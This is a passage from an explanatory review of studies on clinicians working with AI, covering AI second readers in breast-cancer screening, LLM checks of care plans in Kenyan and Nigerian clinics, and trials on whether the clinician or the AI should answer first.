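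Much of the AI's disadvantage came from its operating point. The researchers had set it to match the average sensitivity of the human first readers, and at that setting the AI's specificity was 71.5 per cent, against 84.5 per cent for the radiologists. Second readers rejected 63 per cent of the AI's false-alarm boxes around large, harmless calcifications but only 21 per cent of those around benign masses.

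They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, most of them small masses or subtle asymmetries, but none that a radiologist had marked. Those 13 are enough to account for the whole gap between the final sensitivity of 85.2 per cent after an AI reading and 90.7 per cent after a human one. Prejudice against machines does not explain these dismissals well, because in six of the 13 cases nobody had told the second reader that the first opinion came from an AI. Readers may have guessed that it did from the number of needless boxes, or they may have found these cancers hard to see.

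Knowing who had read first made second readers more willing to correct errors, which they did in 19.1 per cent of readings when they knew and 13.6 per cent when they did not. Those figures combine AI and human first readers, so they do not show that suspicion of the AI was the cause. The high proportion of cancers and the lack of earlier mammograms also make the study a poor guide to ordinary screening. Even after reweighting the results to a realistic cancer rate, Sossavi and colleagues estimate 208 recalls per 1,000 women with the AI first and 168 with a human first, both several times what European programmes usually accept.

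### A live trial in Stockholm

The radiologists in the ScreenTrustCAD trial made decisions about real patients' care, whereas the readers in London and France knew that their decisions would not affect any patient. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, describe how a Stockholm hospital had an AI from the Korean company Lunit read the mammograms of 55,581 women alongside the usual two radiologists. None of the three saw the others' opinions at first. If any of them found a mammogram abnormal, two radiologists discussed it using all three opinions, including the AI's scores and outlines, and decided whether to recall the woman.

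Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out which cancers each combination would have sent to the discussion.

| Who read the mammograms | Sent to discussion | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

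When the AI replaced one of the two radiologists, 21 per cent more women were sent to discussion, but 4 per cent fewer were recalled after it. Here too, people removed the AI's extra false alarms. This time, though, one radiologist with the AI still found slightly more cancers than two radiologists did.

The table also shows that the panel recalled 87 (4.6 per cent) of the 1,898 women whom only the AI had flagged, and that 19 of those 87 had cancer. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a later analysis by the same team, in which the panel recalled 14.2 per cent of women flagged by just one radiologist. Only 3.4 per cent of those recalled women had cancer, compared with 22 per cent of the women recalled on the AI's flag alone. For every 1,000 women flagged by just one radiologist, the panel recalled 142, of whom about 5 had cancer. For every 1,000 flagged only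 by the AI, it recalled 46, of whom 10 had cancer.

This suggests that the panel wanted stronger evidence before acting on the AI's word, and may have dismissed some cancers as a result. Dembrower and colleagues reasonably suggest that this was because the panel knew two colleagues had already looked and seen nothing. A woman flagged by only one radiologist had also been cleared twice, but once by the AI. The team acknowledges another possible explanation, that the AI picks up signs less obvious to the human eye. Follow-up of interval cancers should show how many of the 1,811 women whom the panel cleared against the AI's advice had cancer.

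Recalling more of the women flagged only by the AI does not necessarily find many more cancers. In the German study by Lehnen and colleagues, the meeting recalled 17 per cent of these women and found about 12 cancers per 1,000 flags. In GEMINI (de Vries and colleagues), the panels recalled only 4 per cent and found 8 per 1,000. The German recall rate was about four times as high, but the meeting found only about 1.5 times as many cancers per flag, although the two studies involved different tools and programmes.

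In ScreenTrustCAD, the panel always knew what the second radiologist thought, so the study did not quite test replacing a reader with AI. Without that radiologist's opinion, the panel might have recalled more women on the AI's advice, which could have raised both the number of cancers detected and the number of false alarms. The result for the AI alone is even more uncertain, because the panel had two radiologists' opinions that it would not have if the AI were the only reader.

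### What simulated arbitration leaves out

Most studies of AI as a second reader simulate arbitration instead of using a panel. They take old mammograms, replace one reader's decision with the AI's, and use a rule to decide how arbitration would have ended. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) did this with 275,900 mammograms from Britain and Hungary. If the first reader and the AI agreed, their decision stood. If they disagreed, the simulation used the original arbitrators' decision, or the original second reader's if the case had never gone to arbitration.

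When both original readers cleared a woman but the AI flags her, there is no arbitration decision to draw on, so the simulation uses the second reader's decision to clear her. The AI can therefore never find a cancer that both readers missed. It had flagged 111 of the 373 interval cancers, but only 27 of these remained flagged after the simulated arbitration. Sharma and colleagues call their detection figures a lower bound, partly because of this rule and partly because their records lack some of the cancers that the original readers missed. They acknowledge separately that real arbitrators might respond differently to an AI's opinion. The simulation also predicted that arbitrations would rise from 3.3 to 12.3 per cent of cases.

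Kelly and colleagues made the opposite assumption about Google's tool, that people would uphold every correct flag. They counted cancers before arbitration and calculated that replacing the second reader with the tool would increase detection by 17.7 per cent. The two London centres showed nearly the same gain before arbitration, from 403 cancers to 473, but the gain was less than 3 per cent after people had settled the disagreements.

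Sharma's harsher rule was closer, keeping 24 per cent of the interval cancers that the AI had flagged, about the same share as the London pairs kept. The match may well be luck, since the tools and centres were different and the rule ignored what was on the mammogram. It also could not have predicted the Stockholm result, where the panel found 19 cancers that both radiologists had passed as normal.

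People may also change how they arbitrate in response to the AI's behaviour, whereas past decisions stay fixed. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, found that recalls rose in some programmes that adopted AI and fell in others, apparently depending on the operating point and on how people arbitrated. These two factors can affect each other. In 2023, Kelly and colleagues ran Google's tool in the background at two London services, without showing its output to the readers. It flagged 11 and 12 per cent of women, about two to three times as many as the first readers did, because the researchers had set its operating point on mammograms from 2016. They corrected the setting after about two weeks. Had the flags been live, arbitrators would have spent those weeks rejecting many false alarms, and they might have kept distrusting the tool after it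 improved.

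## Language models checking care plans in Kenyan and Nigerian clinics

Arbitration needs spare experts, and many clinics have none. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the OECD average. Patients there often see only a health worker with a three-year diploma. A large language model (LLM) can read that worker's notes and criticise the care plan before the patient leaves.

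Researchers tested two such systems in 2025, one in Kenya and one in Nigeria. In both countries, physicians who later read the records preferred those written with the LLM's help, but other measures showed little or no benefit.

### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers see patients on their own. The first version of its LLM tool, AI Consult, gave feedback only when officers clicked a button, which they did in about 60 per cent of visits. Since January 2025 the tool has run automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Whenever the officer fills in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, an LLM, with instructions that summarise local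 guidelines and give examples of good and bad entries. The LLM returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red means a problem that could endanger the patient. It opens a box that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but they can leave the plan unchanged.

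Penda first considered running the check when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. But by then, officers had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda made missing vital signs a red alert because a diagnosis without them is unsafe. Gaps in the patient's history set off so many red alerts in early tests that Penda relaxed the rule, fearing that officers would start ignoring the alerts.

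### Fewer errors on paper

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in the background without showing its alerts. Korom and colleagues then asked 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The results below are for March and April, after officers had a month to get used to the tool.

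| Type of error | Reduction with the tool | Plausible range | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 22–41% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 1–19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7–24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7–18% | 14 |

These figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57 per cent of visits without the tool and 49 per cent with it. Since they found errors in about half of all visits, they probably counted many that were too small to affect the patient. They also had difficulty rating errors consistently. Two physicians who rated the same record agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance.

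The tool had little effect on diagnosis and treatment until Penda pressed officers to use it. In February, officers with the tool already made 17 per cent fewer errors in history-taking and 14 per cent fewer in tests, but only 6 per cent fewer in diagnosis and 4 per cent fewer in treatment, and the last two differences could be chance. At first, 35 to 40 per cent of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then coached the officers who had the tool and told each of them how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20 per cent in that group and stayed at 40 per cent in the other, where nobody could see the alerts. The coaching may therefore explain some of the improvement. Penda also rewarded officers for turning red alerts to yellow or green, which they could do only by changing the record.

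Penda phoned patients about a week after their visit, but about 60 per cent did not respond. Among those who did, 3.8 per cent of patients treated by officers with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of those treated by officers without it. That difference could easily be due to chance.

All but one of the study's 18 authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the physicians who rated the records. Those physicians did not know which officers had the tool, so they could not easily have favoured it. But Penda and OpenAI both stood to gain from a good result, so the findings needed a more independent test.

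### The randomised trial

Agweyu and colleagues ran that test at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in designing or analysing the trial. Two of the authors held stock options in Penda.

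The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a hospital or other higher-level facility, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failure. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which officers had the tool.

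Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) whose officers had the tool, slightly more than the 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) whose officers did not. But after adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The likely reason is that the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If the tool's patients were concentrated in clinics where treatment fails more often, the tool would look worse overall even if it helped in every clinic. An invented example with two clinics comes close to the trial's figures:

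| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 45 of 3,000 (1.5%) | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) |
| Clinic B | 35 of 1,000 (3.5%) | 75 of 3,000 (2.5%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 87 of 4,000 (2.2%) |

The adjustment makes the comparison fairer, but it does not show that the tool worked, because the confidence interval runs from a 45 per cent reduction in the odds of failure to an 8 per cent increase. In absolute terms, the best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and the true figure could plausibly be between 13 fewer and 1 more. The raw difference is no evidence of harm either, since it is eight failures among more than 9,000 patients.

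*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an NPR story published by Michigan Public, reports "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. The figure comes from the adjusted odds ratio, but a reader could easily take it to mean that fewer patients in the tool's group had treatment failures. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so these are not 14 independent confirmations.

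### What the trial could have missed

The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2 to 1 per cent, but it would have needed four or five times as many patients to detect a one-quarter reduction. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference. Hospital admissions and deaths were rarer still, affecting 14 patients in the tool's group and 17 in the other group, far too few to show whether the tool prevents or causes serious harm.

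The comparison may also have understated the tool's effect. The trial began in the same network four days after Penda's earlier rollout ended, so some officers in the control group had probably just spent weeks using the tool. Korom and colleagues had found that officers learned from it. Among officers who saw the alerts, the share of visits in which the LLM's first check of any part of the record raised a red alert fell from 45 to 35 per cent. It hardly changed among the others. If officers retained what they had learned after losing access, the trial's two groups would have been more alike than intended.

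Some benefits would not show up within 14 days. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. If she had sent him home and he had recovered from the cold, the visit would probably have counted as a success in a trial like this one.

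### Red alerts and what officers did with them

The same panel of family physicians rated the records of 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool had about 70 per cent higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Narrower measures of care did not show the same improvement. Among patients with a fever, 42 per cent received correct antibiotic treatment (including none when none was needed) when officers had the tool, and 46 per cent when they did not. With the tool, officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7 per cent of eligible adults, compared with 5.5 per cent without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the antibiotic comparison included only 315 patients.

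The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the LLM's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought only 284 of these decisions were justified.

That leaves 716 unjustified decisions. At most 232 of these were outright refusals, so at least 484 came from officers who had followed some of the advice. The panel presumably objected mostly to their leaving out the rest. Officers followed unsafe advice in at most 42 of the 1,000 cases, so by the panel's standard, under-reliance was a much bigger problem than over-reliance.

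That standard may be too harsh, because an officer can have a good reason that the record does not show. The tool can also misread a reason given in the notes. One officer in the earlier study complained about red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Still, such cases would have to be very common to account for most of the 716. If officers often ignored good advice, that could help explain why better advice did not lead to clearly better outcomes.

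The LLM cost about 4 US cents per patient. In an analysis planned after the trial, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that officers with the tool spent 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics. At that price, a clinic might reasonably use the tool on the chance that it helps, but the 4 cents do not cover the software around the LLM or the coaching that got officers to pay attention to it.

### Judging two plans for the same patient

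*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared two plans that the same health worker wrote for the same patient, whereas the Kenyan trial compared different patients seen by different officers. The paper, which has not been peer reviewed, covers 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The patients were seen by 21 community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma and normally work under a nurse or physician.

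Each visit went as follows:

1. The health worker examined the patient and wrote a diagnosis and plan, including what to prescribe if a test came back positive.
2. The LLM read the notes and gave written feedback.
3. The worker revised the plan or left it alone.
4. A physician examined the patient separately, wrote another plan and treated the patient.
5. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, unless the physician had already ordered them.
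6. The physician judged the worker's two plans, labelled A and B, without being told which was the revised one.

The study plan, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2025), describes the LLM's feedback as "second opinions" meant to resemble what a reviewing physician might say. No patient received treatment based on this feedback. The health worker always gave the first opinion, and a Stanford-led trial compared this order with the reverse.

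The physician in this design knows things that the worker may not have asked about or written down, which someone reviewing only the records couldn't know. But the study had no group of workers who revised their plans without feedback, so it can't separate the effect of the LLM's advice from the effect of taking a second look.

For the first few weeks, a software fault always put the original plan first. Abaluck and colleagues therefore used only the physicians' ratings made after 25 February, which left 450 patients with complete ratings. They used all 660 patients for comparisons that did not depend on the physicians' opinions.

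### Many changes, little improvement

The workers revised the tests in their plans for 33 per cent of patients, the diagnoses for 41 per cent and the prescriptions for 54 per cent. They said that the LLM had helped them give better care in 95 per cent of cases and reported an LLM error in only 0.5 per cent. Having to write an explanation may have discouraged them from reporting errors. In a survey at the end, 56 per cent of respondents agreed that the LLM's feedback had contained errors.

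The physicians found an error in 64 per cent of the original plans. The rate was 0.9 percentage points lower for the revised plans, a difference that could easily be chance. Revised plans were 2.5 points less likely to leave out a medicine the patient needed and 2.2 points less likely to leave out care instructions, but they included more tests that the physicians thought useless, 10 per 100 patients instead of 8. In about half the cases, the physicians judged both plans equally harmful, and in the rest they favoured the revised plan only slightly more often than the original.

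Dislike of AI does not explain these ratings. Physicians correctly guessed which plan was the revised one 58 per cent of the time, and they tended to rate a plan more favourably if they thought the LLM had helped with it. Accounting for their guesses hardly changed the results.

### Academic reviewers and on-site physicians

Three academic physicians, trained in family and community medicine, reviewed the records of 59 of these patients, with two rating each case. Abaluck and colleagues had picked patients for whom the on-site physician thought the original plan was especially harmful or the revision was especially good or bad. The academics could read the on-site physician's notes and the test results but never met the patients.

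| Effect of the revision, same 59 patients | Academic reviewers | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Plans with a risk of long-term harm | −8.4 points | −6.5 points |
| Plans judged less harmful than the other version | +25.4 points | −7.1 points |

All three of the academics' results were statistically significant, but none of the on-site physicians' were. The on-site physicians' figures are imprecise because there were so few patients, and part of the gap between the two groups could be chance. The gap is widest on the simplest question: which of the two plans was less harmful.

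Most of the disagreement seems to have been about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. In one example of the feedback, the worker had prescribed naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure, to a woman with leg pain and a blood pressure of 163/107. The LLM advised measuring her blood pressure again and, if it was still high, treating it before giving her naproxen. Its instructions had described high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of a severe heart condition.

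A reviewer who reads that record sees a dangerous number that the original plan ignored. An on-site physician may think that treatment would not help with the pain the patient came in with, or that she would be unlikely to keep taking the pills. The academics may also know more about the long-term risks. Abaluck and colleagues cannot tell which explanation is right. The advice about naproxen looks sound, and the on-site physicians' view should not count as correct just because they met the patient.

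### What the laboratory tests add

The tests provide a way to check the plans without relying on anyone's opinion of them. The table shows how many patients with and without each condition had a test for it included in each version of the plan. Patients count as not having a condition if they tested negative for it or had no relevant symptoms.

| | Patients | Test in original plan | Test in revised plan | Test in physician's plan |
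|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria, present | 15 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Malaria, absent | 560 | 300 | 278 | 129 |
| Urinary tract infection, present | 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Urinary tract infection, absent | 339 | 25 | 38 | 11 |
| Anaemia, present | 49 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Anaemia, absent | 400 | 37 | 60 | 16 |

After the LLM's feedback, the workers ordered 22 fewer malaria tests for people without malaria. For the other two conditions, they ordered 36 more tests for people without the condition and found two more people who had it. Extra tests can be worthwhile when they are cheap, and a urine test cost about 50 US cents. But the workers were choosing the wrong people to test, since about 4 per cent of the added anaemia tests were positive, compared with 11 per cent among all patients in the anaemia comparison.

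The one case of malaria lost in the revision was due to the worker's mistake. The LLM had said to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the drug.

Abaluck and colleagues also checked whether each plan would have given patients the right treatment for these three conditions. The plans failed to do so in 7.4 per cent of cases, and the revisions lowered that by 0.4 percentage points, again a change that could be due to chance. The physicians did not do especially well either. They ordered tests for only 16 of the 79 cases, fewer than the workers did, though they also ordered far fewer needless tests. A plan that moves closer to the physician's is therefore not always better.

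### Which advice the workers followed

The LLM suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient, although it was instructed to be brief. Abaluck and colleagues used a newer LLM, GPT-5, to assess whether each suggestion would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's. It classified 53 per cent as bringing the plan closer, 35 per cent as moving it further away and 12 per cent as having an unclear effect.

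The workers followed about a third of the suggestions. Of those they followed, 58 per cent brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with the 53 per cent expected if they had chosen at random. Their published counts also give the share of each kind of advice that workers followed:

| Subject of the advice | Followed, if it brought the plan closer | Followed, if it moved the plan away |
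|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Other advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| All | 37% | 34% |

The workers could hardly tell good advice from bad on tests or on what to ask and examine, but they did better on prescriptions and advice to patients. The gain on prescriptions was still small. Per 100 patients, the workers accepted about 25 helpful changes and 15 unhelpful ones, while their original prescriptions differed from the physicians' in about 270 places. A direct count of the drugs in each plan is even less encouraging, because the revised plans contained about 5 more drugs per 100 patients that the physician had not prescribed than the original plans did.

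Research staff had trained the workers to treat the feedback as possibly wrong and to adopt only what they agreed with. This required workers to recognise mistakes, but those who knew enough to judge the advice reliably would need it less. Although the workers had the final say, they were therefore a weak safeguard against the LLM's errors, much weaker than the radiologists who removed most of an AI's false alarms in breast screening.

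### Why better records may not mean better care

An LLM that checks notes and a physician who later reviews them rely on the same document. They can detect a diagnosis that does not fit the symptoms or a high reading that nobody has dealt with, but not a symptom that the worker never asked about. The LLM can therefore remove the faults that a record review would find and leave the others in place.

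Abaluck and colleagues tested how much the missing information mattered. They replaced the worker's description of each patient with the physician's, kept the worker's plan, and asked the LLM for feedback again. Its advice on laboratory tests improved, with about 10 more helpful suggestions and 7 fewer unhelpful ones per 100 patients. The rest of its advice hardly changed, and it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's. Better notes would have solved only a small part of the problem, although the physicians' notes may have been incomplete too.

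A record can also improve without any change in what the clinician did. By the end of the first Kenyan study, notes averaged about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the extra text probably reflects questions officers would not otherwise have asked, and some may only record things they had always done. In the trial, officers could copy the LLM's wording into their notes, so the panel was partly rating text the LLM had written. When Korom and colleagues had LLMs rather than physicians rate the records, the apparent reduction in treatment errors rose from 13 per cent to between 19 and 22 per cent. One reason may be that officers had been revising their notes to pass an LLM's checks.

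Reducing errors may have little visible effect on outcomes, because most patients in primary care get better anyway. The physicians in the first study found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but treatment failed for only 2 per cent of patients in the trial. If every failure came from a treatment error and the tool prevented 13 per cent of those errors, there would be 2 or 3 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, well within the trial's range of 13 fewer to 1 more. The two Kenyan studies are therefore compatible, because the tool may have improved treatment without changing outcomes enough for the trial to detect.

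Patient outcomes can mislead as well. In the first study, 7.9 per cent of patients who received an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3 per cent of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients who expect an antibiotic may look for one elsewhere if the officer rightly refuses. Better prescribing could then look worse if further visits are counted as a bad outcome.

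### Season, setting and older models

Both studies took place in clinics that were already better than most. Penda audits its officers' work regularly, and the Nigerian clinics train their workers to avoid overusing antibiotics and malaria drugs. An LLM might help more where care is worse, although poorer notes might also give it less information. The Nigerian study ran mainly in the dry season, when few people have malaria, so it provides little evidence on whether the LLM helps workers detect it. The workers also knew that nobody would act on their plans, which may have made them less careful about what they accepted from the LLM.

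The LLMs were already dated when the results appeared. The Kenyan trial used GPT-4o, and Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) name the Nigerian model as GPT-4 in *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?*. Newer models would probably give better advice. That could matter a good deal in Kano, where nearly half of the suggestions did not bring the plan closer to the physician's. It would matter less at Penda, where the panel approved of more than nine-tenths of the advice in red alerts but officers fully followed only a fifth of it. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because advice is much harder to act on once the officer has explained the plan to the patient.

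## Whether the clinician or the AI should answer first

In the Kenyan and Nigerian clinics, the health worker wrote a plan and the LLM read it before giving advice. With this order, the clinician may be reluctant to change an answer they have written down, and the LLM may be biased towards the answer it has read. If the AI answers first, the clinician may be biased towards its answer.

### The arguments for each order

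A clinician who answers first gives a judgement that the AI cannot have influenced. If the AI then reaches the same answer without seeing the clinician's, their agreement is stronger evidence than if one had copied the other. The first answer also leaves a record of what the advice changed, so a hospital can count the errors the AI corrected and those it introduced. That record may also matter in a jury trial. According to the UCLA Health press release *Researchers pose five guiding questions to improve the use of artificial intelligence*, delaying the AI's output may help physicians keep their diagnostic skills. Patients may prefer this order too. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants said without prompting that they wanted the physician to form an assessment before seeing the AI's.

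The main objections to having the clinician answer first are that answering twice takes time and that people become attached to their first answer. *The Devil's Advocate*, a study of 30 physiatrists (rehabilitation physicians), argues that giving advice after the clinician has answered makes a contradiction more obvious and can threaten senior experts, whose standing rests on deciding for themselves. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, those who answered first were harder to mislead. But the same commitment to a first answer could make people reject good advice.

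*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* measures both effects. In one part of the experiment, participants recorded an answer and saw the AI's only if it contradicted theirs. They kept their answer in 84 per cent of these contradictions when the AI was wrong, but also in 41 per cent when the AI was right, so they could tell good advice from bad fairly well but still rejected many valid corrections. In about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, the participant had already made the same mistake and so saw no contradiction. Overall performance did not differ significantly between the ways of presenting advice.

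### Nineteen veterinary radiologists

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided whether each of 33 findings was present. The AI estimated how likely each finding was and flagged those it rated at 60 per cent or more. Eleven radiologists saw its output together with the X-rays. The other eight answered first, then saw the output and could change their answers.

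Those eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5 per cent of those that conflicted with the AI. The radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong. On findings that experts usually agree about, these radiologists were right 96 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 62 per cent when it was wrong. For those who answered first, the figures were 94 and 66 per cent. If these small gaps are real, showing the AI first leads to fewer errors when the AI is right on more than two-thirds of such findings.

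Overall accuracy is not very informative here because only 7 per cent of the findings were present. The AI was right on 94 per cent of all findings, but someone who reported nothing would have been right on 93 per cent. Radiologists who saw the AI's answer first missed 16 per cent of the findings that were present, compared with 17 per cent for those who answered first. Of the findings they reported, 42 per cent were real when they saw the AI's answer first and 39 per cent when they answered first. The study was too small to distinguish these differences from chance.

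The flags did seem to influence radiologists. Those who saw them from the start reported 48 per cent of the findings that the AI had rated just high enough to flag and 20 per cent of those it had rated just too low, a gap of 28 points. Radiologists who answered before seeing the flags reported 40 and 25 per cent, a gap of 15 points. They rarely changed an answer after seeing a flag, so most of their gap probably reflects real differences between the findings. Seeing the flags from the start may therefore have added about 13 points to the gap. The flags had little effect on findings that needed urgent care.

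Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice took no longer than those who saw it first. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although individual radiologists varied widely. Answering first made the AI seem less helpful. Radiologists who did so called its advice useful for 17 per cent of images, compared with 36 per cent in the other group. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. When they reported a critical finding the AI had not flagged, they wanted a second opinion in 9 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for radiologists who saw the AI first. A department that relies on a second expert to settle disagreements may therefore do better to refer them automatically than to let the person who answered first decide whether to refer them.

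### The Stanford-led trial

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 US physicians, 39 of them still in specialist training. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and suggested up to three next steps. Two other physicians scored the answers without knowing who had used the AI or when.

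The AI was a version of GPT-4 with instructions written for the trial. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians gave it the case and could read its analysis before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered using their usual resources, such as medical reference sites and Google. They then gave the AI the case and their answers, read its response, and could revise their answers. In both groups, the AI could also compare its diagnoses with the physician's, criticise each one and discuss the case.

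| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 75% |
| Physicians with the AI second | 82% |
| Physicians with the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives the AI's own score as 90 per cent. This appears to be the median, which the discussion section gives as 89.5 per cent. The average was 87 per cent, and both the median and the average are based on only 30 of the AI's responses.

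The AI-first group scored 3 points higher than the AI-second group, but the true difference could plausibly be anything from 2 points lower to 8 points higher. Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. The AI-first group did clearly better on the final diagnosis and next steps (called "actionable decisions" in the paper), scoring 8.9 points higher (plausible range 1 to 16).

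This result is the trial's best evidence for letting the AI answer first, but actionable decisions were one of several secondary outcomes. The statistical test also treated every case as independent, although each physician answered about four, and the researchers randomised whole sessions of up to five physicians rather than individuals. Both choices can make a result look more certain than it is. Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory.

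Physicians in the AI-first group took 57 seconds less per case, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. But all six were in the AI-second group, and removing people from only one group can undo the balance that randomisation creates.

### Where the 75 per cent comes from

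The trial had no separate group working without AI. The 75 per cent is the average score of the AI-second group's first answers, so the trial cannot show how much of the rise to 82 per cent came from the AI and how much came from taking a second look.

The AI-first group's 85 per cent comes from different physicians, so that comparison does not have the same problem. But the physicians who set the baseline presumably knew they could revise their answers later, and may have put less effort into the first attempt. Everett and colleagues offer some evidence against this from an earlier trial with the same cases, in which physicians using only their usual resources had a median score of 74 per cent.

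The pattern of changes also suggests that much of the improvement came from the AI. After seeing its response, physicians in the AI-second group improved their actionable decisions in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. On the four-point scale for these decisions, they gained 102 points in total and lost 13. A second look alone would probably not have produced so many more improvements than declines, at least if physicians resemble the medical students who abandoned right answers as often as wrong ones when they reconsidered. But because reconsidering alone can also make decisions worse, the AI may not have caused all 12 declines.

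These physicians were much more willing to change their answers than the veterinary radiologists had been. All 14 who never discussed a case with the AI still changed something after reading its analysis. Adding a diagnosis to a list may feel less like admitting a mistake than reversing a yes-or-no answer does, and the reasons the LLM gave may also have persuaded them. How readily clinicians change a first answer therefore seems to depend on the task and on the form of the advice.

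### When the AI has read the clinician's answer

The trial's instructions told the LLM to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's answers. But the physicians had pasted those answers in with the case. An LLM generates each word from all the earlier text in the conversation, so telling it to ignore the answers does not remove their influence.

Everett and colleagues checked a random sample of 29 cases from each group. When the LLM had seen a physician's three diagnoses, its supposedly independent list included all three in 14 of the 29 cases. In the AI-first group, where the LLM had seen no diagnoses, its list matched all three of a physician's diagnoses for the same case in only 1 of 29.

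The two groups therefore differed in how independent the advice was, as well as in when physicians saw it. If the AI-first group did make better decisions, the reason may be that its advice was more independent, rather than that physicians respond better to early advice. A third group, in which physicians answered first and the LLM never saw their answers, could have separated these explanations.

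### Expert and misleading input

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, examined the effect on the LLM in more detail. The team overlaps with the earlier ones, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft is an author of all three papers. It took 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and tested eight LLMs in 21 settings, which differed mainly in how much an LLM reasoned before answering. Each LLM analysed each case 20 times under each of three conditions:

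- without any clinician's opinion
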